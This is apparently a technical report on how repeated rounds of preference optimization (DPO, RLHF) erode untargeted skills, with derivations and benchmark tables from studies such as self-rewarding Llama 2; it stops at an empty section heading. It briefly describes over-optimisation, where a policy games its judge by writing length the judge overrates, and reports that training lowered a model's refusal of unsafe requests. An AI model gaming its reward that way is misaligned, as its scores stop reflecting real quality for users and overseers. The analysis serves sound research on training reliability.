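# Forgetting and Loss of Capability over Repeated Rounds of Preference Optimization

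## How preference training is repeated and what can erode

Preference optimization trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same request, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. Developers usually do this after pretraining the model on a large body of text and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. Many developers repeat preference optimization in rounds. In each round, they sample new responses from the latest model, rank them, and train the model on the rankings. Meta put its Llama 3 models through six rounds, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), and *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a production chat system whose developers add new preference data at every iteration.

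Developers track each round with some measure of progress, typically a win rate against another model or a score from a reward model. The model can improve on that measure every time while getting worse at something nobody is measuring, such as doing arithmetic, estimating how likely it is to be wrong, or giving varied answers. A small loss in a single round may be worth the improvement, but each round starts from the model the last one produced, so small losses could add up. This report is about whether they do.

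### From a preference pair to a loss

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The usual statistical assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The judge is equally likely to prefer either response if their rewards are equal, and has a 73% chance of preferring the higher-reward response if the rewards differ by one unit.

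Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a separate reward model to such pairs and then trains the policy against it. The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the language model itself, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt; $\theta$ stands for its weights. The aim is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big].$$

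The first term is the average reward over prompts from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and responses from the policy. The second penalizes the policy for moving away from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the SFT model. The distance is measured by KL divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses and is zero when the two models agree exactly. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty per unit of KL divergence. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only near the kind of responses it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may put all its probability on a single high-reward answer.

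Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), does away with the separate reward model. The policy that maximises the objective above has a known form,

$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing but the pairs and the two models:

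$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x).$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training minimises its average over the dataset. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is positive when the policy assigns a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and negative when the policy assigns a lower one.

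In one example pair, the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −42, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value in the Llama 3 recipe and in several of the academic ones. If the policy starts out identical to the reference, both log-ratios are zero, $\sigma(0)=0.5$ and the loss is 0.693. After some training, the policy gives the chosen response −38 and the rejected one −47, so the log-ratios are +2 and −5. Multiplied by $\beta$, they differ by 0.7, which gives $\sigma(0.7)=0.668$ and a loss of 0.403. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because the weight on its gradient has fallen from 0.5 to $\sigma(-0.7)=0.33$.

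Now suppose training had taken the chosen response to −43 and the rejected one to −52. The log-ratios are −3 and −10, so the scaled difference is again 0.7. The loss is again 0.403 because DPO's loss depends only on this difference, but the chosen response has become twenty times less likely than it was. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

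With a larger $\beta$, a smaller difference between the log-ratios produces the same gap. At $\beta=0.5$ they need to differ by only 1.4, compared with 7 at $\beta=0.1$. So a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference. But the loss compares the two only on the responses in the dataset. If the pairs are all requests for advice, no term in the loss directly keeps the policy close to the reference on a history question.

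Notation varies between papers. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write the penalty as $1/\beta$ in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, so a large $\beta$ there means a weak penalty.

### The loop

In outline, a round of iterative DPO goes like this:

1. Take the current policy. In the first round this is normally the SFT model.
2. Choose a set of prompts, either the same ones every time or new ones.
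3. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy.
4. Have a judge score them. The judge can be a person, a reward model, a program that checks the final answer, or the policy itself.
5. Pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one, and drop prompts where the scores tie.
6. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss.
7. Treat the result as the current policy and go back to step 1.

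Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, sample four responses per prompt and have the same model grade each one out of five. They average three gradings of each response and pair the best response with the worst. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use problems with known answers, so they sample 30 solutions per problem and pair right ones with wrong ones. In the RLHF version of the loop, developers refit the reward model on the new judgements and then run reinforcement learning against it.

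*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) argues that repeated rounds give better coverage than collecting more pairs at the start. A dataset gathered in advance covers a small part of what a model could write, and as training proceeds, the policy shifts toward responses that no pair covers. Sampling from the latest policy, which gives on-policy data, provides comparisons between responses the model now produces. This is a good argument for fresh comparisons, but it does not settle how to build the rest of the loop, where published recipes differ on three choices.

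One design choice is which model each round starts from. Most academic recipes continue from the previous round's weights, so each round inherits whatever changes the last one made. The alternative is to return to the SFT model every time and carry only the data forward. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also describe a middle course, which starts from a blend of older and newer weights. Meta's six rounds look like restarts, since the Llama 3 recipe describes SFT and DPO as running on top of a pretrained checkpoint.

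The choice of reference model also affects how far the policy can drift. If the reference stays fixed at the original SFT model, the penalty counts all the drift since the beginning. If it moves up to the previous round's model, the penalty counts only the drift within the current round. In the closed form above, with a moving reference, the same reward in every round and training carried to its optimum, each round multiplies the policy by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$. After three rounds the exponent is $3r/\beta$, the same as training once with $\beta$ at a third of its stated value. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) goes further, describing the moving reference as essentially optimising the reward with no KL penalty. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) raises the concern that if noisy preferences introduce errors into one round's model, the next round is anchored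 to those errors.

In a single round of DPO, the starting model and the reference model are usually the same, but over several rounds they can differ. To save training time, Dong and colleagues start each round from the latest model, but they keep the SFT model as the reference throughout.

A round can use only the newest preference pairs, all the pairs so far, or a sample of them. The Llama 3 recipe fits the reward model to every available pair but runs DPO mostly on the latest batches. The two responses in a pair can also come from different sources. In the iterative DPO set-ups in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026), the chosen response comes from the latest model and the rejected one from the initial model, with no judge ranking them.

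| Recipe | Each round starts from | Reference model | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | previous round's model | previous round's model | newest only, same prompts |
| Dong and colleagues | previous round's model | original SFT model | all so far |
| Roe and colleagues, continued | previous round's model | previous round's model | latest model's responses over the initial model's |
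| Roe and colleagues, restarted | initial model | initial model | latest model's responses over the initial model's |

The procedures called "iterative DPO" differ in ways that would be expected to affect forgetting, so a finding about the procedure in one row of this table may not apply to the others.

### Four kinds of damage

Forgetting is a decline in a model's existing skill at tasks the training did not target. All of a model's skills share the same weights, so an update that improves the tone of its advice can disturb its long division. Researchers often call the drop in standard benchmark scores that accompanies preference training an "alignment tax". A lower score does not prove that the model has lost the knowledge. A model that has learned to write long, chatty answers may still give the right number, but surround it with so much text that the grading script fails to extract it.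 Users may be poorly served in either case, but the two problems need different fixes.

In over-optimisation, the quality that training was supposed to improve falls while the judge's score keeps rising, because the policy has learned to produce what the judge overrates, such as length. Repeating the training could plausibly help or hurt. Fresh judgements on the policy's current output can expose an exploit and correct the reward model, which is why Wolf and colleagues describe iterated RLHF as a common mitigation. But if the judge keeps making the same error, every round rewards the policy for exploiting it.

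Loss of diversity is a narrowing of the range of responses. Some narrowing is intended, since training is supposed to move probability from bad answers to good ones. It becomes damage when good alternatives disappear too, and at the extreme lies entropy collapse, where nearly all the probability sits on one response or a few. Narrowing also starves the loop. A judge cannot rank four copies of the same answer, and a prompt that yields only copies contributes no pair. (Model collapse, the loss of rare content in models trained on earlier models' outputs, is a related problem.)

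Finally, preference training can erode calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Preference training can worsen calibration without changing any answers, by making the model more confident in all of them.

These four can decline separately. A policy can keep its accuracy but lose its variety, or keep both and become overconfident, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other three.

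### How to measure them

The measure of forgetting is the change in score, in percentage points, on a benchmark the training did not target. On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 60% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so a one-point drop between rounds could easily be chance.

Detecting over-optimisation requires comparing the training reward with scores from a better judge that was not used in training, such as human raters or a much larger reward model. Divergence between the two is a sign of over-optimisation.

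For mathematics and code, researchers often measure diversity indirectly with pass@1 and pass@N. Pass@1 is the share of problems that the model solves in one attempt, and pass@N is the share that it solves in at least one of $N$ attempts. For example, if a model solves each of two problems half the time, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 94%, because it rarely fails four times in a row. Suppose that after training it always solves the first problem but solves the second only one time in ten. Pass@1 rises to 55%, which looks like an improvement if only single attempts are measured, but pass@4 falls to 67%.

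Two other measures are computed directly from the text or the probabilities. The distinct n-gram score is the number of different runs of $n$ words in a set of responses, divided by the total number of runs. "The answer is four" and "the answer is 4" contain six two-word runs, four of them different, for a score of 0.67; two identical copies would score 0.5. Longer responses repeat more words, so scores are comparable only between texts of similar length. Entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. Four equally likely responses have an entropy of 1.39 (with natural logarithms), and four with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. A language model has too many possible responses to list, so researchers tend to average the entropy of the next-word distribution along sampled text.

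Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. One sorts the answers into $B$ bins by confidence and, in each bin, compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall in bin $b$. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.9 and it gets 45 right, which is 75%, a gap of 0.15. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.6 and it gets 26 right, or 65%, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Zero would be perfect, but a low ECE is no sign of a good model: one that is right half the time and always 50% confident scores zero. The absolute value also hides direction, and here the model is overconfident in one bin and underconfident in the other. Results depend as well on the number of bins and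 on whether the confidence comes from the model's probabilities or from a figure it states in words.

### Compared with what?

All of these measures need a baseline, and over several rounds the obvious one can mislead. Here are invented scores for a skill that the training did not target:

| | Starting model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 50 | 60 | 57 | 54 |
| Change from starting model | | +10 | +7 | +4 |
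| Change from previous round | | +10 | −3 | −3 |

The model has lost six of the ten points it gained in round 1, and two more rounds at the same pace would leave it below where it began. Comparing only the last model with the first shows a gain of four points and hides this loss. This pattern is plausible because the first round often teaches a model something easy and general, such as finishing its reasoning before it answers, and that one-off gain can mask a slow decline for some time.

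The starting model is the right baseline for deciding whether the whole procedure was worthwhile, but the wrong one for deciding whether to run another round. The best round so far is also a flawed baseline, because the highest of several noisy scores is probably high partly by luck, and some fall afterwards is to be expected even if nothing has eroded. A steady decline over two or more rounds is better evidence of erosion than a single drop from a peak, though it is hard to detect with only three rounds.

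The way iterations are numbered can also make the baseline unclear. Yuan and colleagues count supervised fine-tuning as the first of their three iterations, so only the other two are rounds of DPO. The baseline for those rounds is the model labelled iteration 1.

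## How a single DPO round lowers probabilities and skills

The size of the losses from one round partly determines how fast they could build up over several. A round of DPO can lower the probability of the preferred responses, which it is supposed to raise, and can weaken skills that the preference pairs don't cover. Researchers have measured both effects, mostly by training models of 2 to 80 billion parameters once on a fixed set of pairs.

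### Why both probabilities can fall

For a single pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta s\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)\big],\qquad s=\sigma\big(-\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big).$$

The weight $s$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the gap widens. Each training step pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down with equal force. If the model stored every response separately, the chosen response's probability would always rise. But both pushes act on the same model parameters, so the push on each response also affects the other.

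Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ changes them by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x)=\eta\beta s\,\big(\|g_w\|^2-g_w\!\cdot g_l\big),\qquad \Delta\log\pi_\theta(y_l|x)=\eta\beta s\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l-\|g_l\|^2\big).$$

Subtracting one from the other gives $\eta\beta s\,\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, which is never negative, so the gap never narrows. The chosen response still loses probability whenever $g_w\cdot g_l$ exceeds $\|g_w\|^2$. This happens when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is sufficiently larger.

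Suppose $\|g_w\|^2=4$, $\|g_l\|^2=16$ and $g_w\cdot g_l=6$, with $\beta=0.1$, $s=0.5$ and a step size of 1. The chosen log-probability changes by 0.05 × (4 − 6) = −0.1 and the rejected one by 0.05 × (6 − 16) = −0.5. This makes the chosen response about 10% less likely and the rejected one about 39% less likely, but the loss still falls because the gap between their log-probabilities grows by 0.4.

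Length can make the rejected gradient larger, since the gradient of a response is a sum over its tokens. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on pairs in which the chosen response was a reference answer and the rejected one came from the model. The rejected response was longer in at least 98% of pairs, and was 2.2 to 3.5 times as long on average.

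Yamamoto and Kawahara's pilot runs show that lowering the probability of whole answers can also strongly affect the tokens they share. Their method reverses the labels on pairs where the model's own answer was factually right, so training lowered the probability of the reference answer in about two thirds of the pairs. Every reference answer ended with the same short template and an end-of-response marker. Training made the marker so improbable that the model could no longer stop, and it repeated one sentence until it hit the length limit. The researchers had to leave the marker out of the loss.

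### Where the lost probability goes

When both responses in a pair become less likely, the DPO loss has no term that determines which other responses gain.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative for the rejected response is larger by a factor equal to the ratio of chosen to rejected probability. If the chosen response has probability 0.2 and the rejected one 0.002, the loss is a hundred times more sensitive to the rejected response's probability. They conclude that this probability collapses quickly, after which training does little except lower it further. The chosen response often shares wording with the rejected one, so its probability tends to fall too, and the freed probability spreads over responses outside the dataset.

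This derivation makes the imbalance look worse than it is. A change of 0.001 matters much more for a response with probability 0.002 than for one with probability 0.2. In terms of log-probabilities, the two derivatives are equal and opposite, as the gradient above shows. The remaining difference is that a log-probability cannot rise above zero but can fall without limit. If the gap between the chosen and rejected responses keeps widening, the further widening must eventually come from a fall in the rejected response's log-probability.

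Yan and colleagues reproduced the whole sequence in a toy network with four prompts and ten possible responses. Eight of the responses appeared in the preference data, each starting at a probability of 0.12, and two did not. The chosen responses became more likely at first, then less likely as probability shifted to the two unseen responses. The network trained on the same pairs for hundreds of passes, whereas developers typically train a language model on its pairs about once. Yan and colleagues say that the toy network amplifies the effect.

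They then ran one round of DPO on real models, Baichuan2 with 13 and 33 billion parameters, using mathematics problems. They varied whether each answer in a preference pair came from the model itself (on-policy) or from elsewhere. GPT-4 graded the trained models' answers out of five, and the table gives the percentage that got full marks, averaged over two test sets.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B | 33B |
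|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| On-policy | On-policy | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Off-policy | On-policy | 32.9 | 44.2 |
| On-policy | Off-policy | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Off-policy | Off-policy | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training on pairs that the model wrote itself gave the best results at both model sizes, and the probability of the rejected responses fell most slowly. For the smaller model, a round on entirely off-policy pairs lowered the score on the skill it was supposed to improve by more than five points. The larger model showed no such loss, so the harm from off-policy data may depend on the model. Iterative DPO normally samples both responses from the latest policy, so it uses the kind of pairs that did best here.

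On-policy pairs have their own weakness, since two samples from one model are often nearly the same. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, found likelihood displacement especially in datasets where the two responses differ by only a few words. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the effect and studied which responses gain probability. In their simplest case, they trained a model to prefer "No" over "Never", and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

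The same thing happened when Razin and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. The model had written both responses in each preference pair, and since it already refused most such requests, many pairs consisted of two refusals. Training it to prefer one refusal over another shifted probability from refusals in general to compliance, and the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Filtering out the pairs whose two responses had the most similar internal representations largely prevented this. So sampling from the current policy does not make a round safe by itself, and the usual practice of dropping tied pairs matters for more than efficiency.

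### What one round costs in skills

In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) made the broadest measurement of the damage outside the training task. They further trained seven instruction-tuned Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. One version of each model had supervised fine-tuning (which they call instruction fine-tuning) on 60,000 examples, another had DPO on 126,000 preference pairs, and a third had fine-tuning followed by DPO. Each stage was a single pass over the data.

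Their test suite draws about 14,500 questions from some 30 existing benchmarks and sorts the results into three groups:

- CAN covers what a model can do when prompted well: knowledge, reasoning, use of supplied text, and whether these hold up under rephrasing or in other languages.
- WILL covers what it does by default, such as which requests it refuses, how much ground its answers cover and how long they are.
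- HOW covers execution: following instructions, producing valid formats, calling tools, and keeping track of a conversation.

Each result is a percentage change from the model before training, so a drop from 60 to 58.5 points counts as −2.5%. Some changes in the WILL group are matters of taste, such as shorter answers, which a lawyer may prefer. The averages therefore mix real losses with changes of style.

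Thede and colleagues compared DPO with fine-tuning, using the same number of examples, mix of domains, learning rate and batch size for both. DPO alone lowered performance by about 2.5% on average, and fine-tuning lowered it by up to about 12.7%. The domain tests give little support to the idea that DPO caused less forgetting because the model also learned less. In the main runs, legal benchmark scores after DPO ranged from no change to a 15% gain, slightly better than after fine-tuning. On medical questions, a judge model preferred the DPO-trained model over the original in 69% to 89% of comparisons, though the DPO data included preferences of exactly this kind.

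The average drop was 2.5%, but some skills fell much further. DPO left factual knowledge almost intact and lowered the Llama models' reasoning scores by 1.2%, but performance in other languages fell by around 9%. Llama models also became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests after training on legal preferences unrelated to safety. In one of the 80-billion-parameter Qwen models trained on legal data, multilingual performance fell by 16.4% while scores for general knowledge and instruction following rose by less than 1%, so a developer who tested only those two skills would have missed the forgetting.

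When DPO followed fine-tuning, it reversed part of the damage, most clearly in the WILL group. The Llama models' instruction following was 13.5% below the original after fine-tuning, but only 1.7% below after DPO. Their answers' coverage of key points went from 14.1% below the original to 4.8% above it. This quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning had changed how the models responded more than it had erased their abilities. However, the preference data also contained general chat and reasoning examples, which could have retaught some of what the models had lost.

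Yamamoto and Kawahara provide a second estimate, from a pipeline with a much more disruptive first stage. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B Instruct on 449 million tokens about 265 stories and articles, training it to predict the next word in raw text. Next, they used their variant of DPO to help the model answer questions about those stories and articles. They tracked its scores on six general benchmarks throughout.

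| | Original model | After continued pretraining | After preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of six benchmarks | 0.658 | 0.595 | 0.587 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.756 | 0.531 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.525 | 0.444 | 0.418 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.554 | 0.497 | 0.507 |

Continued pretraining accounts for 0.063 of the total fall of 0.071, and the preference stage accounts for 0.008. The mathematics score also fell in a second experiment, which used Llama 3.1 8B and a more lenient grading script, from 0.773 to 0.518 and then to 0.474. The script in the first experiment accepted only answers in a strict format, so the grading problem described earlier may have contributed to the loss there.

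Half of the preference stage's training data consisted of general preference pairs included to prevent forgetting, which helped keep the loss small. The effect also varied between models. In the second experiment, the same kind of stage changed the six-benchmark mean by −1.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, +0.2 for Qwen3 8B and −2.1 for a small Gemma model. Yamamoto and Kawahara found that the loss depended on how much training had changed the model, not on how many tokens it had seen. A run that hardly changed the model's answers on the target task lost 0.2 points, while others given the same amount of data lost about 1.5.

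General benchmarks can also miss damage close to the training task. In their second experiment, Yamamoto and Kawahara taught models facts that change over time, such as which team a footballer played for in a given year. When they then applied ordinary DPO, Qwen3 8B's accuracy on those facts fell from 0.844 to 0.485, while its average on the six general benchmarks rose by 0.9 points. Accuracy fell because the rejected responses were the model's own answers, and about 87% of them were factually correct but worded differently from the reference. DPO made the newly learned facts less likely along with the wording.

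### Adding an imitation loss

The most common remedy for likelihood displacement is to keep imitating the chosen response during DPO. Developers add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, the same loss that supervised fine-tuning uses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x).$$

Here $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen response and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. Unlike the DPO loss, this term increases whenever the chosen response becomes less likely, regardless of how the probability of the rejected response changes.

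In the earlier numerical example, with $\alpha=1$ and a chosen response of 100 tokens, the term adds 0.01 to the upward push of 0.05. The chosen log-probability still falls, but it changes by 0.06 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = −0.06 instead of −0.1. The DPO push fades as the pair's gap widens, while the imitation push does not, so if the gradients stay the same, the chosen response starts to gain probability once $s$ drops below 0.2. The term therefore limits displacement but does not rule it out, and its effect depends on $\alpha$ and response length.

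Pang and colleagues made the NLL term a central part of *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*. They started from Llama 2 70B Chat and ran up to four rounds. These are the percentages of test problems the model solved:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 55.6 | 73.1 | 78.0 | 81.1 | 81.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 84.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 | – |
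| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 20.8 | – |

Without the term, one round on GSM8K reached 61.8% accuracy instead of 73.1%, and the probability of the chosen solutions fell during training instead of rising. Fine-tuning the model on the chosen solutions first and then running plain DPO reached only 60.3%. The model apparently has to keep imitating the chosen solutions during DPO to counter DPO's tendency to lower their probability.

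This is strong evidence that the NLL term helps a model learn the target skill, at least when the chosen and rejected solutions are as similar as two attempts at the same arithmetic problem. It is much weaker evidence about forgetting, because Pang and colleagues trained and tested on the same kinds of problem. They also did not run the later rounds without the term, so the experiment cannot show whether displacement would have accumulated.

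In *ChatGLM-RLHF*, Hou and colleagues (2024) used a similar loss to counter forgetting. After preference training, their chat model began to give wrong answers about its own identity and to write invalid JSON, though these problems had little to do with the preferences it was trained on. They added a supervised loss on a small set of human-annotated prompts and responses, alongside the usual KL penalty. Because these examples are separate from the preference pairs, the loss can protect skills that an NLL term on the chosen responses does not cover, but only if the developers know to include them.

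Too much imitation also does harm, because it turns DPO back into supervised fine-tuning, the more damaging method in CapTrack. Yan and colleagues saw a version of this trade-off in poem writing when they weakened the push against rejected responses by giving them a smaller $\beta$ than the chosen ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1 for chosen responses, lowering it slightly for rejected ones helped, but below 0.08 performance stopped improving consistently. The danger is probably smaller in iterative DPO, where the model wrote the chosen response itself and has less to change to imitate it.

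The term also affects how to read the CapTrack figures. Thede and colleagues list an "RPO α" of 0.2 among their DPO settings, which in a widely used training library is the weight of an NLL term. The Llama 3 recipe also includes an NLL term. If RPO α means the same thing in CapTrack, 2.5% is the average drop from DPO with this protection, and DPO without it might cause a larger drop.

### From one round to several

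If every round removed 2.5% of the remaining capability, six rounds would remove about 14%, more than fine-tuning removed in CapTrack. At 0.8 points per round, six rounds would lower scores on Yamamoto and Kawahara's six benchmarks by nearly five points. These figures are extrapolated from single stages, and there are reasons to expect the true losses to be lower or higher.

It could be lower because some losses probably occur only once. A model that has already shortened its answers need not shorten them by the same amount in the next round. Later rounds may also change the model less. In Pang and colleagues' work, the gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. If forgetting increases with the amount of change, it should shrink too.

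However, a model can change a lot even when it gains little. At the higher of their learning rates, Yamamoto and Kawahara saw accuracy on the target task peak partway through a single pass and then fall by about six points by the end, with both ordinary DPO and their own variant. Halving the learning rate cut the fall to between one and one and a half points, so the damage from one round depends heavily on how hard a developer trains.

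A moving reference model is another reason for concern. The policy and the reference are identical again at the start of each round, so $s$ returns to 0.5 for every pair, including any that the last round had already separated. The push that causes displacement restarts at full strength, and the new reference already reflects any drop in the chosen responses' probability from earlier rounds. Neither CapTrack nor *Style-Debiased DPO* tests this, since neither resamples responses from the updated policy and trains again. They find that a careful single round causes average losses of a few percent or less, with much larger losses in particular skills, but measuring how quickly these losses accumulate requires experiments that repeat the rounds.

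## Three rounds of self-rewarding training on Llama 2 70B

In January 2024, Yuan and colleagues published the experiment that introduced self-rewarding training. They trained Llama 2 70B on its own grades of its own responses. They wanted to see whether a model could get better at both writing responses and judging them at the same time. Forgetting was a side issue, but they published scores on nine standard benchmarks after every stage, so readers can track any losses from one round to the next.

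Yuan and colleagues used human data only at the start. They took it from Open Assistant, a public set of conversations in which people had written and ranked the responses. They used 3,200 top-ranked responses to teach the model to follow instructions, and 1,630 further examples to teach it to grade. To make the grading examples, they had a model fine-tuned on the first set write a short justification and a score for each response, and kept those whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human ranking.

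Under the grading prompt, a response earns up to five points, one each for being relevant, covering a substantial part of the question, answering its basic elements usefully, being a comprehensive and well-organised answer from an assistant's perspective, and being expert and free of extraneous material. With this additive prompt, the fine-tuned model ordered 65.1% of pairs the same way humans did, compared with only 26.6% with a prompt that set out five grades as a multiple-choice scale.

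Fine-tuning on both sets produced a model called M1. A separate Llama 2 chat model wrote new prompts, and M1 answered them and graded its own answers. DPO on the resulting 3,964 preference pairs produced M2. M2 repeated the procedure, and DPO on its 6,942 pairs produced M3. M1 is therefore the baseline for the two DPO rounds. In a trial without the grading examples, the model typically scored its answers four out of five. This left only 541 usable pairs for the first round and 429 for the second, and the resulting models performed much worse.

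| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.94% | 15.38% | 20.44% |
| MT-Bench score, out of 10 | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with human rankings when judging | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mean response length, in characters | 1,092 | 1,552 | 2,552 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares the model's response to each one with GPT-4 Turbo's. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades short conversations. M2 and M3 were trained on no new grading examples, so their improvement at judging is a by-product of the DPO rounds. That improvement is small, at a point or two per round, whereas the grading examples had already raised agreement from 65.1% to 78.7%. With only 541 test examples, the later gains could be partly chance.

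### Losses on standard benchmarks

These benchmark scores include two earlier models for comparison, the original Llama 2 and a version fine-tuned only on the 3,200 instruction examples.

| | Llama 2 | Instructions only | M1 | M2 | M3 | M1 to M3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 80.20 | 76.49 | 78.14 | 74.84 | 72.35 | −5.79 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 57.40 | 55.97 | 57.51 | 54.51 | 53.13 | −4.38 |
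| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 85.30 | 85.17 | 84.99 | 84.27 | 83.29 | −1.70 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 50.70 | 51.48 | 53.02 | 51.23 | 49.28 | −3.74 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 82.80 | 82.59 | 82.92 | 81.94 | 80.79 | −2.13 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.80 | 50.72 | 60.27 | 59.29 | 57.70 | −2.57 |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 25.30 | 34.35 | 35.48 | 33.07 | 31.86 | −3.62 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 68.90 | 69.76 | 69.34 | 69.31 | 69.37 | +0.03 |
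| OBQA (elementary science) | 60.20 | 57.80 | 57.60 | 57.60 | 58.40 | +0.80 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the models "did not lose ability" on these benchmarks, since most scores stay close to those of the two earlier models. They add that a drop would not be surprising, because the training prompts were mostly unrelated to the skills tested.

The paper's conclusion holds for some skills and some baselines. On GSM8K, M3 scores 7.0 points above the instructions-only model and 0.9 above Llama 2, but 2.6 below M1. On Natural Questions, it scores 6.6 points above Llama 2 but 3.6 below M1. Fine-tuning had raised both scores, and the DPO rounds reversed part of the gain. On five benchmarks (both versions of ARC, HellaSwag, SIQA and PIQA), M3 scores below all three earlier models, so the conclusion fails there whichever baseline is used. The DPO rounds did no visible harm on MMLU and OBQA.

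The decline was also steady. Seven of the nine benchmark scores fell in both rounds, and the average of all nine fell by 1.5 points in the first round and 1.1 in the second. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is a much less likely explanation for seven scores falling twice in a row.

It is less clear what the model lost. In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues point out that ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, SIQA, PIQA and OBQA are text-completion tasks. The model writes nothing, and its answer is the option with the highest log-probability. DPO changes those probabilities directly, including for text outside the preference pairs, so a lower score may reflect a shift in what kind of text the model finds likely. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the OBQA score rose under the same method, and scores also fell on GSM8K and Natural Questions, which require written answers. Those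 two tests require an exact match, though, so wordier answers may account for part of the fall.

### Longer responses as a rival explanation

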